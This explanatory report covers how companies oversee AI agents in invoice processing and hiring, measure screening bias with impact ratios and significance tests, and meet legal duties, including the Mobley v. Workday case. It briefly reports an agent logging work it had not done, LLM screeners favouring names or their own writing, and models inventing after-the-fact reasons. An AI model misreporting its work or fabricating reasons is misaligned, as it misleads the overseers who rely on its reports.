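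User-written rules performed poorly. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made a request. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. A "never" rule for private data would have stopped every unrequested action in that category without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

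A company should therefore avoid sending reviewers questions it can already answer. For example, it should require a telephone check whenever a bank account changes, and giving a clerk an "approve" button for that case makes the check optional.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a survey of reviewers' confidence would be a poor test of whether review works.

### What reviewers have in front of them

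Reviewers often see a summary of what the agent did, and the summary can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log although the cart contained only two. When people used the agent to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

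The researchers then tried other displays. Participants were least likely to find errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A display that set out the task's requirements did better, so the researchers built a new interface that also listed the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

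The groups were too small to show which display is best. But an interface that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could be harmful in a payables department, where managers can easily measure speed. The screen should show the invoice, order and delivery record, with the fields that don't match marked. The agent's explanation can appear after the reviewer has looked at these documents.

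People may also be most useful when they check something the software cannot. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the sub-agents' errors. These figures aren't comparable with the 70 per cent in the invoice example, because the agents were also catching errors. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In accounts payable, software can check the arithmetic, so the clerk can ask why a small workshop would need 400 bearings.

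### Approving everything, or the risky cases and a sample

A cautious company might want a person to approve every action. In the example, that would take 2,000 hours a month, or more than 12 full-time jobs. If reviewers still caught 70 per cent of errors, they would find 210.

People can instead approve the 800 flagged invoices and check a random 200 of the 9,200 that went straight through. This takes 200 hours and catches about 169 errors. Approving every invoice would catch 41 more but take another 1,800 hours, or about 44 hours per extra error. Few invoice errors are worth that much staff time. Some actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, could cost the company a great deal and are hard to reverse. There are few enough of these that people can still approve every one.

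For now, cost is a stronger reason than attention for choosing risk-based approval. The usual argument about attention is that people pay more of it when the system interrupts them less. NIST's warning about reflexive approvals supports this, as does the problem Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their oversight with risk, trust and time pressure. But Yan's results don't show that fewer requests make people more careful. People who saw only ten requests spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw all 18, yet they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens in the third week of a month-end backlog.

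None of these studies tested random checks, so the case for them rests on arithmetic. Of the 9,200 unflagged invoices, 60 are wrong. A sample of 200 contains 1.3 errors on average and has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of errors would find about one a month, after 40 hours of work.

The sample justifies 40 hours of review because it provides evidence about the other 9,000 invoices. Over a year, the company checks 2,400 unflagged invoices, enough to estimate roughly how many errors the agent lets through. If a model update multiplied those errors by five, the average monthly sample would contain six or seven errors. Reviewing flagged invoices, however carefully, would not reveal the increase. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose their own tend to pick familiar suppliers or short invoices.

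The same method can be used in hiring. A recruiter who receives the agent's top 40 of 600 applicants could also read 30 applications chosen at random from the other 560, mixed with some of the top 40 and with the scores hidden. If the recruiter would have interviewed several of the 30, the agent's ranking or its cutoff should be checked.

### Signs that review is failing

COSO's suggested measures for transaction processing include the age of exceptions, the size of the queue, and how often staff override the agent or reverse its entries. It doesn't give normal levels for them, so each company has to establish its own. Several patterns deserve investigation:

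- **Very fast approvals.** If a careful check takes 12 minutes and most approvals take 30 seconds, reviewers are probably not opening the documents. Easy cases do go faster, so the company should look first at the time spent on invoices that later proved wrong.
- **Almost no overrides.** In the example, reviewers should reject 168 of 800 flagged invoices, or 21 per cent. A fall to 2 per cent could mean that the agent now flags too many valid invoices. If a second person rechecks a sample and still finds errors, the reviewers have stopped catching them.
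- **An ageing queue.** The average age can hide a few very old cases, so the company should also track the oldest, along with how many arrive and leave each week.
- **More reversals of automatic postings.** Staff are finding errors after the event, which suggests that the threshold lets too much through.
- **Different results for similar work.** If the system assigns cases at random and one reviewer rejects 25 per cent while another rejects 3 per cent, at least one of them needs help. The same is true if approvals rise sharply towards the end of each day.
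- **Identical reasons.** COSO recommends attaching the reason for an override to the transaction. Fifty entries that all read "checked, OK" are little better than none.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of automation wears down the skills that oversight needs, so a reviewer who misses errors may not be careless. An employee who only approves an agent's matches gets little practice at matching. They recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers and keeping up reviewers' knowledge of the work. In accounts payable, clerks could match some invoices from start to finish without the agent, which would also fit COSO's advice to repeat reconciliations manually from time to time.

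A high approval rate can also mislead the people who set the threshold. If reviewers approve 98 per cent of flagged invoices, a manager may conclude that the agent is too cautious and ask for a looser threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Before loosening the threshold, the company should have someone who hasn't seen the earlier decisions recheck a sample of the approved invoices.

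## Measuring whether screening disadvantages a group

One rejected applicant's record can't show whether a hiring agent disadvantages women. The employer has to find every point at which applicants drop out, count each group there, and judge whether any gap is large enough to matter and too large to be due to chance.

### Where applicants drop out

A hiring agent may find candidates, parse their CVs, rank them, interview them and send refusals. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) defines selection as filtering or assessment that materially affects access to employment. By that definition, selection can happen at all five stages, including those that look clerical.

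When an agent searches a database for candidates, people whose profiles don't fit its search terms never learn that the job existed. An agent may also parse CVs into fields such as job titles and dates. If it misreads a two-column layout and records ten years' experience as none, a minimum-experience rule will remove the applicant.

Ranking removes applicants when nobody opens their files, as with the 560 below the top 40 in the earlier example. Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday. He alleges that employers using its screening platform often rejected him within minutes and before anyone had opened his file (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

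Applicants also drop out at the interview stage. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. In the study's second experiment, the interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about the same share finished. If an employer considers only applicants who finish, and parents of young children drop out more often, the interview disadvantages those parents before a model scores any answers.

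### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a screening procedure advances 200 of 1,000 men and 75 of 500 women, giving selection rates of 20 per cent and 15 per cent. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which here is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning the procedure selects one group substantially less often than another.

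The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, treats 0.80 as a benchmark, not a legal determination. EU and Spanish law have no equivalent threshold.

The ratio does not show whether chance could explain the gap. For that, the employer can divide the difference between the rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by luck alone:

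z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for all applicants, 275 / 1,500 or 18.3 per cent. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the five-point difference is about 2.4 standard errors. If men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing, a gap at least this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time. Analysts commonly treat a difference of more than about two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

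With small numbers, the four-fifths rule can raise a false alarm. Suppose the 600 applicants for the customer-service job are 400 men and 200 women, and the top 40 contains 30 men and 10 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold, but the difference between the rates is only 1.2 standard errors. If two more places had gone to women instead of men, the ratio would have been 0.86. An employer that fills ten such jobs with the same agent and settings can pool the results. If the selection rates stayed the same, the difference would be 3.7 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

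When many people are screened, the four-fifths rule can miss a real difference. In Barcelona, the agency shortlisted 6.74 per cent of women and 8.12 per cent of men for jobs paying more than €24,000. The ratio of these rates is 0.83, which passes the rule, but a gap that size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. An employer should therefore consider the ratio, the significance test and the number of people in each group together.

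The rule's official standing in the United States is uncertain. On October 16, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, sent the White House for review a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of the EEOC's Guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The arithmetic does not depend on the Guidelines. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that the same statistics can also serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

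### Applicants whose group is unknown

An employer can calculate these ratios only for applicants whose group it knows. In the Barcelona data, 24 per cent of records were missing gender and 14.5 per cent were missing country of origin.

Missing gender data can change the impact ratio. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 men and 500 women, another 300 applicants did not state their gender, and 60 of them advanced. If all 300 were men, the ratio would stay at 0.75. If all were women, it would rise to 0.84 and pass. If the 60 who advanced were men and the 240 who did not were women, it would fall to 0.41. The last case is extreme, but the employer can't rule it out from the declared answers alone.

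Employers can ask for this information on a voluntary form that the agent cannot read, and report the share of missing answers beside every ratio. In the United States, a July proposal from the EEOC (2026) would end employers' reports on the makeup of their workforce. According to National Law Review, this proposal and a separate one on the Guidelines' record-keeping rules could together remove the main federal requirement to collect applicants' demographic data, though some state and local requirements would remain.

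### Three stages that each pass

A company often buys the search tool, the ranking model and the interview software from different vendors, and each vendor may test only its own product. The table shows 1,000 men and 1,000 women going through three stages, each with an impact ratio of about 0.9.

| Stage | Men who advance | Women who advance | Ratio at this stage | Difference in standard errors |
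|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV filter | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Ranking | 200 of 500 | 162 of 450 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Interview | 100 of 200 | 73 of 162 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 | 73 of 1,000 | 0.73 | 2.1 |

If a group's selection rate is 90% of the highest group's at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails because the ratios multiply to 0.73. A significance test at the ranking or interview stage would not detect the difference either, because fewer people are left. The employer has to compare the people selected at the end with everyone who applied, which no single vendor can do.

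Overall figures can also show no significant gap when there are gaps within particular job types or age groups. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in full-time roles, the agency shortlisted 9.00 per cent of women and 11.87 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.76. In part-time roles, women did slightly better than men. The ratio was also below 0.80 for mid-salary jobs and for women aged 46 to 55.

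Shortlisting figures don't cover people who never entered the pool. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have cut them from the dataset. The search platform allowed filtering by age and sex, and the agency kept no record of which filters its analysts used.

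The audit can't show what caused the gaps. Analysts searched the platform and built shortlists by hand, so the effects of their choices can't be separated from those of the software, and the data didn't include candidates' skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell also works for Eticas, which carries out such audits. The figures still show why an employer should break results down by stage and type of job, as long as each group is large enough to give reliable results. Only 285 records belonged to non-binary candidates, and the audit presents their very low shortlisting rate as merely indicative.

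### CVs that differ only in the name

Researchers can separate the model's effect from the rest of the hiring process by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 6,006 real US job postings. Told to act as a hiring manager, each model considered one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs with a distinctively Black and a distinctively white name, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs with a man's and a woman's name.

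GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 per cent of all pairs. In an earlier field experiment, large US companies' response rates to the two groups differed by 1.6 percentage points. None of the models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white or male names, and most significantly favoured Black or female ones. In the table, positive numbers indicate an advantage for white or male names.

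| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gaps in the other direction were 3.01 points in favour of Black names, from Llama-3.1-8B, and 5.80 points in favour of women, from Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on either measure. The researchers suggest that changes to the later stages of model training explain the reversal. They did not test this explanation, and the claim about older models is based on GPT-3.5-turbo alone.

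These gaps are differences between selection rates, whereas an impact ratio divides one rate by the other. If a model advances 60 per cent of one group and 58 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.97. If it advances 10 and 8 per cent, the same two-point gap gives a ratio of 0.80. A small preference therefore matters more when an employer interviews only a small share of applicants.

Other studies have found different patterns. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that retrieved CVs favoured white-associated names and disadvantaged Black men most. Retrieving CVs from a large collection is a different task from answering yes or no about one candidate, and the studies used different models. An employer can't assume that a result for one task will hold for the other.

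Name tests also leave out most differences between real applicants. Suppose an agent marks down anyone with a career gap of more than a year. In a paired test, both CVs have the same gap, so the agent treats them equally and passes. Among real applicants, if a larger share of women than men have taken more than a year out to care for children, the same rule would lower women's selection rate relative to men's. A model with no preference for male names could therefore produce an impact ratio of 0.75. The employer needs both tests because the impact ratio measures the combined effect of all causes, and a name test isolates one of them.

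### Whether telling the model to be fair works

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested this kind of instruction on five models, using Japanese-format CVs. All five favoured women, and still did when told to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The study identifies the name as the main clue to gender, so hiding names from the model is a more direct remedy. But a CV can reveal gender in other ways, such as by mentioning maternity leave or membership of a women's football club.

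Some earlier studies had found that simple instructions could eliminate such bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, attribute the conflicting results to how realistic the tests were. They added details that a working system would contain, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, even with the anti-bias instructions. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

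Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to race and gender and neutralised them while it was running. This reduced bias in every scenario they tested. An employer that rents a closed model through a vendor usually can't do this itself, but it can run the paired test with its own job advertisement, instructions and cutoff instead of relying on a vendor's test with a generic prompt.

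### When AI reads what AI wrote

Many applicants now write their applications with the same kinds of model that employers use to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common to test whether models preferred versions they had produced. The models preferred their own versions 67 to 82 per cent of the time, according to a summary by Pagan and colleagues. Candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist.

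Pagan's team asked what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators had only the letters, their average preference ranged from 0.45 points above their norm for letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.53 below it for letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop. When they also had the CVs, the strongest average preference for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points.

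The effect is smaller than in the earlier study partly because that study compared a model's own CVs with human ones, while Pagan's team compared cover letters by different models and left the CV unchanged. A small preference can still change who gets through. In the worst pairing of models, the difference in writing tools alone pushed about 1.8 of 25 stronger candidates behind weaker ones. Evaluators consistently marked down the two models that run on applicants' own computers, so people who don't pay for AI may be at a disadvantage. The employer won't see this in its figures for race or gender unless use of the tools also differs between those groups.

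Bias also depends on which model evaluates the applications, in ways an employer could not predict. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine evaluators when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more biased when CVs were added. An employer should therefore test its agent with the same documents it will use in practice. For example, it could have several models rewrite past applicants' letters and check whether the agent changes its ranking of them.

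### Interviews by an AI voice agent

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a hiring process in which AI collected information and people made the decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one by a human recruiter. Applicants in a third group could choose either interviewer. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and the applicant's standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

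The firm made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI group and 8.70 per cent in the human group, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. The firm's recruiters had mostly expected equal or worse results from the AI. On average, the AI covered more topics, and applicants gave it more of the information that recruiters use.

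Recruiters gave higher scores to AI-led interviews than to their own, so some of the extra offers could reflect more generous scoring. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start and 6 per cent more likely to remain after a month. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

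The AI interview also had drawbacks. Five per cent of applicants ended it because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7 per cent of the interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The recruitment firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

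Applicants in the AI group were less likely to report gender discrimination (3.30 per cent against 5.98 per cent). But only 14 per cent of those who received the survey completed it, and people's impressions can't replace a comparison of offer rates. An employer using such a system should also check who hangs up and whose calls fail. If the speech recognition is less accurate for one regional accent, applicants from that region may drop out during the interview, even when recruiters judge every transcript fairly.

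These results are compatible with the experiments in which models favoured certain names or writing styles, because those experiments asked the model to judge applicants. PSG's voice agent asked questions from a structured guide, and people judged the applicants. They also had a test score that the agent had not influenced. PSG's results therefore support using an agent to interview applicants much more than using one to reject them.

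### Whether the score predicts good work

An agent can treat groups equally and still choose badly. A lottery would give every group the same chance of selection and an expected impact ratio of 1, but the people it picked would be no better at the job, on average, than those it rejected. A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which in hiring usually means that it predicts job performance. A valid score can still disadvantage a group, so the employer has to test for bias and validity separately.

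In their review, Zhao and Wei warn against claiming more than a test can support. A model may predict very accurately which candidates recruiters will click on or invite. But past clicks also depend on which profiles the recruiters saw and on their personal preferences, so this accuracy does not show that the model can identify good employees. None of the 40 works they coded established that a system could safely make final employment decisions on its own.

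The direct test is to compare scores with later results. Suppose an employer hires 200 people, and after a year 70 of the 100 with higher scores have met their targets, along with 68 of the 100 with lower scores. The scores barely predicted who would do well. The managers who assess the new staff should not know the scores, because a high score could influence their assessment.

This test leaves out rejected applicants, because the employer has no performance data for them. If everyone it hired came from the top 40 of 600, their scores may be too similar to reveal a relationship between score and performance that exists across the whole pool. The employer could extend the random check of applications from below the cutoff by interviewing a few of those applicants and hiring the ones who do well. That would give some evidence about the people the agent would have rejected, though it might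 take several rounds of hiring to collect enough.

A screening score can also become less valid over time. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work, which found that widespread use of AI made written applications much less informative. As a result, employers there hired high-ability workers 19 per cent less often. An agent that scores cover letters may have worked well when writing a good one took skill and effort, but an employer can't assume its scores still identify the best candidates now that a model can write the letter in seconds.

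## What employers and vendors owe applicants

An employer that tests its hiring agent thoroughly can still break the law by not telling applicants that it uses the agent. Depending on where they live, applicants may be entitled to notice, an assessment of the tool, some human involvement, an explanation and a way to challenge the result. Few places require all five, and some of the rules have not yet taken effect.

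| Law | What it adds for hiring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit and notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California civil rights rules | Ban on discrimination through automated systems | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Notice and a ban on discriminatory effects | In force since January 1, 2026 |
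| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | Employers must comply from January 1, 2027 |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Limits on solely automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for "high-risk" systems, including hiring | Start moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 |

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that puts duties on both developers and users of such systems. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Employers there should check the current text, because summaries of the original act may be out of date.

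US federal law has no special rules for AI in hiring, but its older bans on discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability apply whatever method an employer uses.

### Telling applicants

New York City requires employers to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using an automated tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Illinois requires employers to say they use AI in hiring. California's privacy rules will require larger businesses to explain what an automated system is for and how it works before they use it.

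Applicants can't easily use their other rights if they aren't told that an employer uses these tools. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that few lawsuits have been filed over the tools, and that experts think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use them.

A notice can also become inaccurate. If an employer tells applicants that an AI agent ranks their CVs, and a vendor's update then lets the agent interview them, the employer needs a new notice.

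### Assessing the tool

New York City's law requires an independent audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before its use. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no pass mark, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. A tool that rejected most applicants over 50 could therefore have a published audit that shows no disparity.

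New York City's law on automated hiring tools applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters weigh all the evidence can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The Comptroller's auditors had found many more possible violations than the city did when it checked the same companies.

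California's civil rights rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant sues. This gives employers a reason to test, even though the rules don't require an audit.

The EU AI Act puts more of the work on vendors. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Before selling one, the vendor will have to manage its risks, examine its data for bias and document how it works. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as converting files, but not systems that profile people. An agent that ranks applicants will almost certainly count as high-risk.

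### What counts as human involvement

California's privacy rules contain the clearest definition of human involvement. A person is involved only if they know how to interpret the tool's output, review it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. By this definition, an agent that shows a recruiter only 40 of 600 applications has decided the other 560 without human involvement.

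The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Employers can rely on exceptions, such as explicit consent, but must then offer safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of applicants could count as an automated decision if the employer draws strongly on it, even if a recruiter sends the rejections.

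The AI Act will require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those conditions help, but Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that a recruiter could meet every legal requirement for human involvement and still pass on the agent's bias.

### Explaining a rejection

US federal discrimination law gives rejected applicants no general right to reasons. In the EU, people subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice held in 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, people will also have a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

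The explanation has to be specific enough for the applicant to dispute. Telling an applicant that they scored 71 against a cutoff of 74 gives them nothing to dispute. If the employer says that the agent found no customer-service experience, the applicant can reply that the CV lists six years of it in the right-hand column. The employer should take such reasons from the fields and criteria the system recorded, because a model asked for a reason afterwards may write a plausible one that had nothing to do with the score.

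### Correcting mistakes and asking for review

Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because the applicant consented or a contract requires it, the applicant can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. California's privacy rules will let applicants opt out of automated decisions unless the employer offers an appeal to someone who can overturn the result.

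In the United States, the strongest right to correct an error comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks on job applicants. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report from an outside company, the employer must give the applicant a copy. That company must investigate any item the applicant disputes.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on January 20, 2026, applicants are trying to apply this law to AI profiles. Their lawyers, including Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC, relied on the federal act and a similar California law instead of suing Eightfold as an employer's agent. Chang links this choice to the software's advisory role, saying that it recommends candidates and leaves the review to a recruiter. Under the reporting laws, the plaintiffs also don't have to prove that the software disadvantaged any group,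 but they do have to persuade the court that a profile of a job applicant is the kind of report these laws cover. If they succeed, vendors would owe access and correction directly to applicants, including those who suffered no discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit is the leading test of whether a vendor, as well as the employer, is liable for discrimination. He sued Workday in February 2023 and did not name any of the employers that had rejected him as defendants.

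His allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is African American, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on these.

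Workday replied that it is a software vendor and that the discrimination laws don't cover it. On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main part of the case proceed. The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional employer's function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software perform that function.

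Lin did not count a vendor as the employer's agent if its product plays no part in choosing whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections.

At the hearing, Judge Lin described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool was doing. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable in that situation unless the vendor could be.

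She also dismissed the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because Mobley had found the jobs himself and had not shown that Workday recruits people for employers. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. The disparate impact claim remained. It alleges that a neutral practice disadvantages one group, and it doesn't require intent. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the order does not establish that Workday's software rejected Mobley, or that it discriminates.

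### The group claim over age

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025) allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

Workday argued that nobody fits that description because it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and that its Candidate Skills Match feature reports applicants to employers as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected them automatically. A "low" score could qualify, but the order did not decide whether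 a "good" score would.

The certification is preliminary. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard of proof, and its only effect was that potential members would be notified and could join. Workday estimated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. That estimate covers all rejections, including those in which the AI features played no part, although Chang describes the collective as aggregating about that many. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

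In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only existing employees, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### Who can see the bias tests

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need data on who applied and how the software treated them. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs the two most direct sources of that data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, which their law firm, Duane Morris, published for employers.

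Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet" did not end their confidentiality. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's contract says the customer owns this data, so the court found that Workday did not control it. The plaintiffs had asked customers for the data, and some had told them to get it from Workday.

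The plaintiffs did obtain Workday's own filings with federal agencies on the makeup of its workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its staff, so the court considered the filings relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. That may protect a company in a lawsuit, but a confidential test can't serve as the published audit New York requires or support an employer's defence in California that it tested properly. It also doesn't help an employer that has only a vendor's statement that the vendor tests for bias. An employer should secure the right to see the results before it signs the contract, or run its own test.

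### The ruling on California law

On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. That was enough of a connection to the state, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process.

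Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave. The claim concerns asthma and a history of cancer. Removing a field labelled "disability" would not prevent that kind of inference. The plaintiffs also added a new theory that Workday is liable as a direct employer because it uses the tools to hire its own staff. Lin struck it out because they did not have permission to add it.

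California's civil rights rules take a similar approach. They define an agent as anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated decision system.

### Workday's case, and what remains undecided

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' experts claim that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15.

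With enough applicants, even a small gap can produce such figures. Suppose a million people in each of two groups apply, and the tool advances 20 per cent of one group and 19 per cent of the other. The difference is about 18 standard errors, but the impact ratio is 0.95. The court will also need to know the selection rates and whether the groups applied for similar jobs with similar qualifications.

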